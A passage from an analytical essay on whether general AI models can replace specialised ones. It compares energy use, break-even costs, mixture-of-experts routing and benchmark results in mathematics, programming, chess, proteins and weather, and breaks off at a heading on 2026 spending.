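Code Llama 7B needs about 14 billion operations to process a token, a tenth of what Llama 2 70B needs, although the two are about equally good at programming. Llama 2 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. Even when it is fixing a line of Python, it uses any parameters it has for unrelated subjects such as Roman history.

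The extra compute needed to run a general model depends on how fast the model has to grow with its range of tasks. A model for 50 languages needs only about 2.5 times as much compute per token as a model for one. If 100 tasks have nothing in common, which is the case that gives the K² rule for training, a model for all of them would need 100 times as much compute per token as a model for one.

Energy use and financial cost aren't exactly proportional to the amount of computation. To produce a token, a processor has to read the model's parameters from memory, and when it handles only a few requests, this takes longer than the calculations. Data centres therefore process requests in batches, so the processor can use the parameters for many requests each time it reads them. According to Michigan Engineering (2026), batching lowers a data centre's overall energy use, although larger batches take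 longer to run.

Batching favours the generalist, because requests for different tasks can share a batch. The earlier example compared a hundred specialists of 1 billion parameters each with a generalist of 40 billion. If one request for each task arrives at the same moment, the specialists together read 200 gigabytes of parameters to generate one token per request, while the generalist reads 80. The generalist still does 40 times as much arithmetic per token, so the specialists are more efficient once every task has enough requests to fill its own batches. A task requested twice a day may take less energy on a generalist that is already running than on a specialist that sits idle between requests.

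### Energy per use in 2023

*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) measured the energy that 88 models used on ten tasks. For each task, the study ran eight popular specialised models on 1,000 inputs from each of three datasets. The average energy per 1,000 uses was 0.002 kilowatt-hours (kWh) for classifying text, 0.003 for finding the answer to a question in a passage, 0.007 for classifying images, 0.049 for summarising text, 0.063 for captioning images and 2.9 for generating images. For comparison, charging a smartphone takes about 0.022 kWh.

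Eight multi-purpose models then performed three of these tasks with only a written instruction and no training on the datasets. The clearest comparisons by task are in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 1,000 uses.

| Task | Specialists | Multi-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying text | 0.32 (one model) | 2.66 and 4.67 (two larger models) |
| Answering questions from a passage | 0.70 (one model) | 2.34 and 2.36 (two small models) |
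| Summarising | 4 to 10 | 20 to 30 |

The gap between multi-purpose and specialised models varied widely. On one set of science questions, the multi-purpose models emitted about 33 times as much carbon as the most efficient specialised models. Across all three tasks, however, the specialised models averaged 0.018 kWh per 1,000 uses, compared with 0.026 kWh for the most efficient multi-purpose model and 0.104 kWh for the least efficient. The multi-purpose models therefore used 1.4 to 5.8 times as much energy on average, less than the "orders of magnitude" stated in the paper's abstract.

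The gap seems to come from how the models produce answers and from their size. A specialist that classifies reviews chooses between two labels, while a multi-purpose model has to generate the word "positive" or "negative" from its entire vocabulary. In summarising, both kinds of model write text, and Luccioni and colleagues attribute most of the difference to size, since the specialists had at most 600 million parameters and the largest multi-purpose model had 11 billion. In text classification, the multi-purpose models were more accurate on average, and the specialists' accuracy varied widely.

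The largest Flan-T5 model has 50 times as many parameters as the smallest but used only 3.2 times as much energy. This is probably largely because Luccioni and colleagues sent requests one at a time to a machine with eight processors and included the power that the seven idle ones drew. Microsoft's *Energy Use of AI Inference* argues that many public estimates are too high because they extrapolate from limited tests and miss the efficiency of large deployments. In a busy data centre, every model would use less energy per request, and the difference between large and small models could be wider.

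### Newer measurements

Recent work suggests that specialised systems have an advantage on simple, well-defined tasks. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) tested how well different models could sort 378 public statements about where Germany should store nuclear waste into 14 categories. They trained simple statistical classifiers on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. They also gave the test to general language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, without any examples. The language models used far more energy and were no more accurate, and sometimes less. Across all the models and machines, energy use ranged from less than a thousandth of a watt-hour to more than a thousand watt-hours.

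Besides being specialised, the classifiers had the advantage of being trained on 189 labelled statements, while the language models were given none. Adding a few examples to the prompt might have made the language models more accurate, but processing them would have used even more energy.

A model's energy use now depends as much on how much it writes as on its size. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) compares ordinary conversation with problem solving, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. For one model, a conversational reply took 95 joules and a reply to a problem took 2,192, or 23 times as much. Each token took 2.1 times as much energy, so the model must have written about 11 times as many tokens. Fortune (2025) reports a similar result from the AI Energy Score project, which Luccioni leads. Models that reasoned used 30 times as much power on average as models that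 couldn't reason or had reasoning switched off.

The extra cost of reasoning doesn't come from the range of tasks a model can handle. A developer can switch off reasoning in some general models, and a model specialised in mathematics may need to reason at length. But a company that sends every request to a general model with reasoning switched on pays for reasoning even to check whether a review is positive.

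Many users also choose a larger model than they need. In *Small is Sufficient*, da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest adequate model for each of the most popular tasks. In translation, a model with 11 billion parameters used four times as much energy as one with 738 million and scored 32.1 instead of 32.0. The researchers estimate that choosing smaller models everywhere would have cut the world's AI energy use by 27.8% in 2025, while always choosing the best-performing model would have raised it by 111%. The possible savings ranged from 1% to 98% depending on the task. The estimates use downloads and website visits as a proxy for how much people use each model, and they compare small models with large ones, whether or not the small ones are specialised.

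### When a specialist pays for itself

A specialist that costs less to run still has to repay the cost of making it:

uses needed = cost of making the specialist ÷ saving per use.

Suppose a company spends $50,000 on a specialised model that costs $0.001 per use, replacing a general model that costs $0.010 per use. The company breaks even after $50,000 ÷ $0.009, or about 5.6 million uses.

The formula also works for energy. Luccioni and colleagues list 543 kWh for fine-tuning a multi-purpose model with 560 million parameters. A specialist that took the same energy to make and saved 0.086 kWh per 1,000 uses (the gap between the specialists' average and the least efficient multi-purpose model) would break even after 6.3 million uses. Including the 10,505 kWh that went into the original model raises this to 128 million. Grangier and colleagues' 72-second fine-tuning would use about 0.01 kWh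 on a 500-watt processor and, with the same saving, break even after about 120 uses. The break-even point therefore depends mostly on whether a suitable base model already exists.

Code Llama's extra training took 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, and the model uses 1.26 × 10¹¹ fewer FLOP per token than Llama 2. The compute saved equals the extra training compute after about 170 billion tokens, or 330 million answers of 500 tokens each.

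The simple formula leaves out several costs. Someone has to maintain the specialist, for example by retraining it when customers start asking about a new product. The specialist may make more mistakes than the general model, or fewer, and mistakes cost money. And general models get cheaper, which shrinks the saving. If F is the cost of making the specialist, M the monthly maintenance, u the number of uses per month, g and s the costs per use of the general model and the specialist, and e the cost of the specialist's extra mistakes per use, then

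months to break even = F / (u(g − s − e) − M).

The table extends the example to a company with a million uses a month, assuming that maintenance costs $2,000 a month and that one in every 500 uses results in an extra mistake costing $1.

| Costs included | Monthly saving | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Making the specialist | $9,000 | 5.6 months |
| Also maintenance | $7,000 | 7.1 months |
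| Also extra mistakes | $5,000 | 10 months |
| Also, the general model's price halves after six months | $5,000, then nothing | Never |

In the last row, the company has recovered $30,000 when the price falls. After that, the specialist saves $2,000 a month but costs $2,000 a month to maintain, so the company never recovers the other $20,000 and would have done better to keep using the general model. If the specialist made fewer mistakes than the general model, as some of the classifiers for the German statements did, e would be negative and the company would break even sooner.

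### How a mixture of experts saves computation

A developer can also make the generalist itself cheaper to run. In a dense language model, most of the parameters in each layer sit in one large block that processes every token. A mixture of experts replaces this block with many smaller ones, called experts, and handles each token in four steps:

1. A small network, the selector, gives every expert in the layer a score for this token.
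2. The layer sends the token only to the experts with the highest scores.
3. The layer adds up the outputs of those experts, giving more weight to the ones with higher scores.
4. The next layer has its own selector and its own experts, and makes a new choice.

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 94 layers with 128 experts each, and every token goes to eight experts per layer. A token therefore passes through 752 of the model's 12,032 experts.

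In a model of this kind, the *total parameters* are all those it stores, and the *active parameters* are those it uses on one token. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) gives 137 billion total and 5 billion active parameters for a model that finds security flaws in software. By the 2N rule, the model needs 10 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same total size would need 274 billion. Microsoft also calls it "a 5B parameter model", which is accurate for computation but not for memory. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 274 gigabytes, while a dense model with 5 billion parameters would take up 10 gigabytes.

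The next table shows which costs a mixture of experts removes in an ideal case. It assumes a hundred unrelated tasks that need 1 billion parameters each and a selector that always picks the right parameters.

| | One specialist | 100 specialists | Dense generalist | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 2 billion | 2 billion | 200 billion | About 2 billion |
| Memory | 2 GB | 200 GB | 200 GB | About 200 GB |
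| Training compute | c | 100c | 10,000c | About 100c |

A mixture-of-experts model removes the extra computation per token. It doesn't reduce memory use, because all the experts have to be in memory in case the next token needs them. The model still has to learn every task, so training it takes about as much compute as training all the specialists.

Memory affects speed and energy as well as the number of processors a company has to buy. For a single request, the processor reads only the experts each token needs, but different tokens in a batch need different experts. If Qwen3-235B assigned each token to eight experts at random, a batch of 10 tokens would use about half of the experts in a layer, and a batch of 100 would use nearly all of them. A busy server therefore reads almost the whole model for every round of tokens, although it spreads that reading over many requests.

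### Whether experts specialise by subject

*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the blocks called "experts" specialise by subject, as their name suggests, by recording which ones five large models used on questions from subjects such as law, medicine, mathematics and programming. If one expert handled law and another handled medicine, a hospital could keep only the medical experts and save most of the memory.

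One of Wang and colleagues' measures is how unevenly a model uses its experts on one subject. This converts into an effective number of experts per layer, much as a loss converts into a perplexity. The table gives this number, assuming that they used natural logarithms. Isolation would be 0 if legal text used the same experts as other subjects in the same proportions, and 1 if it shared none with them.

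| Model | Experts per layer | Effective number, legal text | Effective number, mixed subjects | Isolation of legal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 128 | 50 | 78 | 0.56 |
| GLM-4.6 | 160 | 106 | 138 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 256 | 188 | 232 | 0.39 |

The Qwen model divides its work by subject to some extent. DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.6 do so much less, and spread legal text over most of their experts. So a developer who kept only the experts that DeepSeek-R1 uses for legal text would probably save little memory. Subject may not be the only cause of these differences. For most subjects, the text comes from a single dataset, so a model could also be responding to the format of the questions, such as multiple choice or computer code.

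The models don't stay with one expert for a whole passage, and they seem to use each one for only a word or two at a time. Across ten consecutive tokens, the chance that at least one expert remained in use throughout was below 1% on average in every model. The choices still aren't random. Over five tokens, the chance was about 3% for Qwen3-235B, which is 32 times what Wang and colleagues estimate it would be if the model chose experts without regard to neighbouring tokens.

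Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on medical and legal text while steering that text towards the experts that already tended to process it. Accuracy on medical and legal tasks rose from 66% to 94.48%, a gain of 28.5 percentage points, though they report an absolute gain of 42.8%. They don't compare this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same text, so the steering may account for little of the gain. They also say the model was originally trained on 30 billion tokens, which is implausibly low for a modern language model. Their routing measurements look more reliable than this experiment.

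Each token uses eight experts per layer, so the reduction in computation is the same whether the experts specialise in law or punctuation, or have no specialism a person would recognise.

### Routing between whole models

A company can also use a router to send each request to one of several separate models, such as a cheap specialist or an expensive generalist. This system routes once per request, instead of once per token in every layer as in a mixture-of-experts model. The models can come from different developers, and the company can replace one without retraining the others.

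If the router costs r per request and sends a share p of the requests to the specialist, the average cost is

r + ps + (1 − p)g.

With the earlier prices of $0.001 and $0.010, sending 90% of requests to the specialist reduces the average cost from $0.010 to $0.0019, a saving of 81% before the cost of the router. The saving is smaller if the hard requests take longer. If each hard request costs the general model $0.050 and the specialist still handles 90% of requests, routing reduces the average cost from $0.014 to $0.0059, a saving of 58%.

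Routers also make mistakes. Sending an easy request to the generalist wastes money, and sending a hard one to the specialist may produce a wrong answer. A company can instead try the specialist first and pass the request on only if the answer fails a check. This works well when answers are easy to check, as when a program tests whether code runs, but no quick test shows whether legal advice is sound.

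In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) describes an experiment on a banking benchmark. The experiment relied on a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model and, in one configuration, sent difficult situations to a larger model, so some of the saving may come from better instructions rather than routing. His costs exclude the developer's time. If the leading model cost $0.10 per task, a 93% saving would cover $10,000 of that time after about 108,000 tasks.

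Price is also a poor guide to which model a router should choose. In *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), 13 general models tried to reproduce the analyses of 20 published biology studies. The average cost per study ranged from $0.35 to $129.14 across models, and the most expensive model didn't score highest. GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.5 had almost equal overall scores, but in a study of fruit-fly cells GLM 5.2 reproduced half of the results and GPT-5.5 reproduced a quarter. A router could use such differences to raise accuracy as well as save money if it could predict them from the request, but 20 studies are too few to show that it could.

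### Microsoft's cybersecurity system

Microsoft launched MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in July 2026 for use in MDASH, its system for finding and repairing security flaws. MDASH consists of more than 100 agents, programs that each do one part of the work by calling language models repeatedly. Suleyman and Gallot (2026) write in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that the new model can handle up to 90% of the tasks. MDASH sends the hardest 10% to GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI.

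Microsoft tested MDASH on CyberGym, a benchmark with more than 1,500 tasks. Each task describes a known flaw in a real program, and the system has to produce an input that triggers it. In *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, Suleyman (2026), who runs Microsoft's AI division, claims that MDASH beat Anthropic's general model Mythos by 12 percentage points "at 50% of the cost". Microsoft sells MDASH and is replacing some of OpenAI's models with its own, so it has a commercial interest in claiming both a higher score and a lower cost.

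The 12 points depend on how Microsoft counted. In August it added a clarification to its announcement with three scores.

| What counts as a success | MDASH's score |
|---|---|
| Any input that crashes the program, even through a different flaw | 96% |
| At least one of several inputs triggers a known flaw | 90.4% |
| The single input that the system chooses triggers a known flaw | 86.3% |

Microsoft's chart compares MDASH's top score with those of four competing models, which range from 83.2% to 85.6%. According to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026), Mythos scored about 83%. If the competitors' scores follow the strictest rule, MDASH leads Mythos by about 3 points and the best of the four by less than 1.

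Suleyman and Gallot measure the 50% saving against the mix of three OpenAI models that MDASH used before, not against Mythos. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Says New Cybersecurity AI Model Helps MDASH Score 95.95%* (2026) points out that Microsoft didn't publish the number of tokens, the number of calls or the mix of tasks behind the figure, so nobody outside the company can check it. It also reports that an earlier version of MDASH scored 96.55% in June, when Microsoft also counted any crash. The new version scores 95.95% by that rule. Microsoft's own numbers therefore suggest about the same performance for half the money.

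Microsoft gives no CyberGym score for MDASH with only GPT-5.4 or only the specialist, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, so it is unclear how much of the performance comes from the specialist. On its own, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash scored zero in all three parts of ExploitGym, a different benchmark in which a model has to turn known flaws into working attacks. Microsoft trained it to avoid offensive work, so it may have refused some of these tasks rather than tried and failed.

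Microsoft also needed a more general model to make MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which it fine-tuned from a programming model. Suleyman says the company trained the same programming model further for work in Excel, so the cost of the base model is spread across two specialised models.

### Small models in agents

In *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier*, Kobsik (2026) describes a wider move towards systems that send most work to cheap specialists and keep leading models for hard cases, though he doubts that Microsoft's small models can match OpenAI's. Dividing work this way suits agents because they break a job into many calls. In *BixBench3*, an attempt at one study averaged 695 calls, 102 million tokens and $43. Many of an agent's calls are narrow and repetitive, such as choosing which program to run next or putting a result into a fixed format. A developer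 can also train a specialist on the agent's past calls.

Specialised systems pay for themselves quickly on large jobs. If they halved the $43 cost of a study, a developer who spent $50,000 on them would break even after about 2,300 studies, rather than after millions of uses.

Each call in a long chain must also be very reliable. If a small model makes one mistake in every 1,000 calls, and any mistake ruins the result, only about half of jobs with 695 calls will succeed. If it makes one mistake in every 10,000 calls, 93% will succeed. Agents can catch and correct some mistakes, but every correction takes more calls.

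A model that is cheaper per token can cost more per job if it needs more attempts. Koch and colleagues found that the highest-scoring agents used fewer tokens and cost less than some of the weaker ones. Google's lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reproduced none of the results. All 13 models were general, so a small model fine-tuned for one step of the analysis might do much better at that step. A developer would still have to compare the cost per finished job rather than the cost per token.

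## Whether one general system can replace many narrow ones

"Replace" can mean that a general system does a job as well as the narrow ones, that it does the job with less computation, or that people use it instead of them. Often only some of these are true. A hospital that already pays for a general chatbot may use it to write letters to patients, even if a small fine-tuned model would write them just as well with a fraction of the computation.

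Most published comparisons measure quality. Many compare a specialised model with a general model released later, so part of the difference comes from a year or two of progress rather than from breadth.

### Fields where general models overtook specialists

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six very hard problems worth 42 points in total. In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points between them. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check each step of a proof, and that the systems then needed two to three days of computation. In 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points, working in ordinary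 language within the 4.5 hours that students get.

This version of Gemini was partly a specialist. Google had trained it further on proofs and other multi-step problems, and given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about IMO problems. The general models in *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark built from new competitions, scored below 40% (fewer than 17 points) on the 2025 IMO.

In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so, according to HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100%* (2026). Four more systems, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly also achieved perfect scores. However, an investor tested these four using AI graders, whereas the IMO's organisers graded the two Chinese entries, according to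 Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026).

General models have also become cheap to use on IMO problems. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, the software company Cline reports running eight models on the 2026 problems, with blind grading. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive general model, scored 30 points for 12 cents. The gold-medal cutoff was 29, so another run might have fallen short, but Google's days of computing in 2024 must have cost far more than 12 cents. Training the general model, however, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 32 trillion tokens.

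OpenAI compared a specialised system with a general one in competitive programming. To build o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), it trained its general model o1 further on programming and added a hand-designed strategy. The system wrote thousands of candidate programs for each problem, then grouped and ranked them to choose which 50 to submit. It scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human contestants. OpenAI's next general model, o3, scored about 396 without a hand-designed strategy for the contest, on the same problems and with the same submission limit. That was enough for a gold medal.

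A version of o3 specialised for programming might have done even better. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a similar attempt to specialise DeepSeek's own general model. The company trained an experimental variant, Speciale, only on reasoning problems and penalised it less for long answers. Speciale reached gold-medal standard at both the IMO and the IOI, which suggests that narrowing a strong general model was still useful.

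Finance provides an older example. In March 2023 Bloomberg published BloombergGPT, a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on 569 billion tokens, roughly half of them from financial documents. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month, and within the year researchers found that it did better on most of the financial tests used for both models. By the 6ND rule, training BloombergGPT took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4, but the research group Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵, some 120 times as much, so GPT-4 would have had to replace about 120 such specialist models before it saved any training compute. That didn't matter to a bank choosing between the two, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 for other reasons.

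### Fields where specialists lead

Stockfish, the leading chess program, examines more than a million positions a second on an ordinary laptop and plays far better than any person. General language models play much worse than Stockfish unless they can run a chess program.

A transformer, the type of network used in language models, can learn to play chess very well if it learns nothing else, so design isn't what limits language models at chess. In 2024 Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on 10 million chess games, using evaluations of each possible move from the chess engine Stockfish as the right answers. The model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games without searching through future moves.

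AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, far outperformed its competitors in an international test in 2020. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, covers more kinds of molecule but does little outside biology. Margarita Belova and four colleagues at Princeton University write in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (March 2026) that general language models are bad at predicting protein structures and should call AlphaFold instead.

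Specialised networks also lead general models in weather forecasting, where the main alternative is physical simulation. Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one processor. It was more accurate than Europe's leading physical simulation on about 90% of the measures tested. The European forecasting centre began running its own network alongside its simulation in 2025.

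These specialists needed little compute compared with language models. The figures for the two specialists in the table are overestimates, because they are calculated as if the processors ran at full speed throughout training.

| System | Parameters in use | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 93 million | At most 7 × 10²¹ |
| GraphCast | 37 million | At most 2 × 10²² |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

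DeepSeek could have trained more than 300 systems like AlphaFold 2 with the compute it spent on V4-Flash.

Specialised systems in these fields have been getting broader too. Microsoft, for example, trained its Aurora model on many kinds of atmospheric data, then fine-tuned it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of cyclones. Aurora can handle this range of forecasting tasks, but not unrelated ones such as writing text.

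### What separates the two groups

Four explanations seem plausible: the form of the data, the amount of reasoning a field shares with others, a fixed goal, and the volume of use. The table covers the first three.

| Field | Leader on quality | Mostly text? | Shares reasoning with other fields? | Fixed goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | Generalist | Yes | A lot | Yes |
| Competitive programming | Generalist | Yes | A lot | Yes |
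| Financial text | Generalist | Yes | A lot | Varies |
| Chess | Specialist | Easily written as text | Little | Yes |
| Protein structure | Specialist | Only the input | Little | Yes |
| Weather | Specialist | No | Little | Yes |

A fixed goal helps developers train specialist and general models in the same way, by letting a computer check every result, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. A computer can test whether a program works as easily as it can tell who won a game of chess.

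The form of the data partly explains why specialised systems still outperform general ones at some tasks. A weather forecast involves millions of numbers on a grid, and a model that writes one token at a time produces them slowly. But the form of the data can't be the full explanation, because specialised systems also lead in chess, where games are easy to write as text.

All six cases fit the explanation that general systems do best in fields that share reasoning with others. Working through a proof, finding the error in a program and interpreting a company's accounts all involve breaking a problem into steps and checking them, so practice at one can help with the others. Knowing how a protein folds helps little with other tasks. This matches the arithmetic experiments, in which learning one task helped with another when the two shared steps. However, nobody measured how much reasoning these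 fields share, and inferring it from where general systems won would be circular. Six well-known fields are also a small sample.

The volume of use affects cost rather than quality. A company that classifies a billion reviews a year can quickly recover the cost of a specialised system, regardless of whether it is more accurate than a general one.

### GPT-3 as a test of whether generality pays

OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 made it possible to test generality on many language tasks at once. One could add up the compute used by the best specialised system for each task in a representative set, and compare the total with the compute GPT-3 uses to do the same tasks at the same quality.

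In 2020, GPT-3 could not match the best fine-tuned system on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with a few examples of each task in its input, while the fine-tuned system scored 89. That system was based on Google's T5 model, which took about a tenth as much compute to train as GPT-3. But T5 had also learned from a huge collection of general web text before Google fine-tuned it, so the scores compare two ways of using a general model and don't show that narrow training is better.

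People nevertheless moved to general models. They could ask GPT-3 for a translation or a summary in plain English, without having to find and learn a separate system for each. They could also try it on tasks for which nobody had built a specialised system. GPT-3's successors then closed the quality gap with specialised systems on most language tasks.

Specialised models have kept their advantage in computation per use. The multi-purpose models that Luccioni and colleagues tested in 2023 used more energy than specialised ones, and in 2025 simple classifiers still outperformed much larger language models at sorting German public statements. GPT-3's successors would be the better choice for most users on money, convenience and quality combined, but a comparison of computation alone could favour either kind of system, depending on the tasks included.

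### Proposals for many specialised systems

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) a future of many AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some would do the research needed to create new services, so the collection could take on almost any task without any single system having broad abilities and goals of its own.

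AI agents that divide a job into many model calls somewhat resemble the collection of services Drexler proposed, though one general model often answers most of the calls, translating text in one and writing code in the next. Drexler was mainly concerned with how people organise AI work, and his services can share a network, so his proposal doesn't settle whether separate networks take less computation.

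Belova and colleagues argue for separate networks. They propose "societies" of small models, each specialised in one field and connected to an organised store of that field's facts and rules. A small general-purpose model, the orchestrator, would divide each request among them. If a storm disrupted a company's deliveries, for instance, the orchestrator would send questions about the weather to one model, about the shipments to another and about liability under the contracts to a third. A final stage would check the answers against one another and against sources such as clinical guidelines or physical laws.

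Belova and colleagues would choose among models by the ratio described earlier, which divides performance in one field by energy use plus a weighted cost. Taken literally, this means a bad model can score highly if its energy use and cost are low enough. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss is right half the time and uses almost no energy, so it would beat any neural network. Belova and colleagues also want performance at or above expert level, and making that a minimum standard fixes the problem. The rule then comes close to choosing the model that meets the standard with the least energy and cost, which could be a general one.

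Some of their evidence is about small or efficient models rather than specialised ones. They cite DeepSeek-V3's $5.5 million training run as support for specialists, but DeepSeek-V3 is a general model. They also cite the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was 11.4 times that of DeepSeek-R1 per output token, but both are general models too.

A laptop running a model with 8 billion parameters used about 3 joules on a short prompt, whereas a long request to DeepSeek-R1 used an estimated 29 watt-hours, or about 100,000 joules. Belova and colleagues warn that these workloads are too different to compare. The same long request used about 7 watt-hours on Microsoft's servers, so where a model runs can change its energy use about fourfold.

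In *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entrant for an essay prize on the future of AI bets that 1,000 different narrow networks would beat one general system at a real business or military objective, given equal data, compute and memory.

The outcome would depend on the field. If the 1,000 networks shared the training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Flash equally, each would get 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, this would train a language model with 4.6 billion parameters on 91 billion tokens. Few professions have produced that much text, and a legal model trained from scratch at that size would have to learn both English and the law from it, so the general system would probably do better. A narrow network looks much more promising for protein structure, since the same compute would cover much of the training of AlphaFold 2.

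### What separate models would lack

Many arguments for general AI are arguments for a list of abilities, such as proving theorems or running long projects. A large enough set of specialised models would have all of these abilities, and it isn't obvious what someone would lose by using these models instead of one general system.

One reply is that no list of tasks is complete. New tasks keep appearing, and each needs a new specialist. Fine-tuning can be very quick when a base model exists, but someone still has to notice the need, collect examples and test the result. For rare tasks this isn't worth doing. If a task comes up ten times in total and a specialist costs $100 to make, that adds $10 to each use, while a general model might cost a cent per use. Drexler answers that AI services would build the new services, which would lower the cost of making a specialist, though for many tasks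 it would have to fall a long way.

If adaptability counts as one of the abilities on the list, the collection needs a model that can pick up unfamiliar tasks from a description. Such a model is a general system by most definitions, so the collection would no longer consist only of specialists.

Other tasks draw on several fields. A hundred fields form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so nobody could train a specialist for every combination, and specialists would have to consult one another. This is easy when a question splits into independent parts, as with the delayed deliveries, but harder when the parts depend on each other. For example, the meaning of a patent may depend on a point of chemistry, and a chemist can't tell which point matters without understanding the patent. Belova and colleagues accept that such cases need several rounds of consultation.

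Specialist models use extra compute when they consult one another. Suppose five specialists each read a file of 10,000 tokens, write a report of 1,000 tokens, and then read the other four reports. They read 70,000 tokens in total, while one general model would read only the 10,000 in the file. The specialists therefore use less compute for reading only if each has fewer than a seventh of the general model's active parameters, which is about 1.9 billion if the general model is DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Belova and colleagues have models of 7 to 14 billion parameters in mind, and five models of 7 billion would use nearly four times as much compute for reading as V4-Flash. On a question that needs only one expert, a single 7-billion-parameter model would use about half as much compute as V4-Flash and, unlike V4-Flash, would fit on a phone.

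DeepSeek found a similar overhead in its own chatbot. Before a chatbot answers, it has to decide whether to search the web, what to search for and what to call the conversation. Developers usually give these small jobs to a separate small model, which first has to read the whole conversation. DeepSeek instead has the main model do them, because it already holds the conversation in its working memory. A separate model with 1 billion parameters needs 10¹⁴ FLOP to read a 50,000-token conversation. V4-Flash can write a five-token decision with about 1.3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, ignoring attention, which is less than a 700th as much. A narrow model can therefore need more compute than a general one thirteen times its size, even on a very simple task.

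### Training specialists and merging them

Some developers now train specialists and then merge them into one general model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek started from a single base model and made specialists in six fields:

- mathematics
- programming
- logical reasoning
- general work as an agent
- programming as an agent
- searching as an agent

Each specialist model learned its own tasks through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model. Models trained on these examples performed only slightly below the specialists, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap.

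For DeepSeek-V4, the company used more than ten specialists and merged them by a different method, called on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from fixed text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to, for example, a mathematics problem, and the mathematics specialist gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer. The student is then trained to match those probabilities more closely. This lets it learn what to do after its own mistakes, which might never appear in a specialist's polished answers.

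DeepSeek trains the student to reduce

Σ wᵢ × KL(student ‖ specialist i),

where wᵢ is the weight given to each specialist and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. If the student gives two possible tokens 50% each and the specialist gives them 90% and 10%, KL is about 0.51. It falls to 0 when they agree.

Other developers followed in 2026. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merger of five specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) one of seven, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) one of twelve. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has only two, one for reasoning and agentic work and one for helpful and safe conversation. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni came from a similar process, according to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026).

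Simpler ways of combining specialists work less well. The KAT-Coder team warns that averaging the specialists' parameters, or training one model on each field in turn, often causes a "see-saw effect", where a gain in one field brings a loss in another. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), combining the parameters of specialists that handle both text and images closed 67% of the gap between the base model and the specialists. Other researchers, using text specialists, closed less than half of the corresponding gap. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) combines parameters only to prepare the student for distillation, by making it more like its teachers.

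One network can apparently hold most of what DeepSeek's specialists in six fields learned, so a lack of capacity probably isn't the main cause of the see-saw effect. The order and method of training seem to matter more. However, the specialists all start from the same base and mostly learn ways of reasoning, which have a lot in common, so the results might be different for chess, proteins and weather. Distillation can also damage abilities that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* mentions that NVIDIA used an earlier version of its student model as an extra teacher in those areas to prevent this.

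Merging the specialists into one model adds to the compute already used to train them and the base model, but it reduces the storage needed later. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model in the family, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion on each token. Ten specialists of that size would have 16 trillion parameters to store, while the merged model has 1.6 trillion and takes no more compute per token than any one of them. It can also answer questions that involve several fields, and it doesn't need a router to choose between specialists.

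A company that only wanted the mathematics specialist would gain nothing from the merger. But developers who sell one model to everybody have evidently decided that specialists are more useful for training a general model than as products.

### What the spending figures for 2026 show

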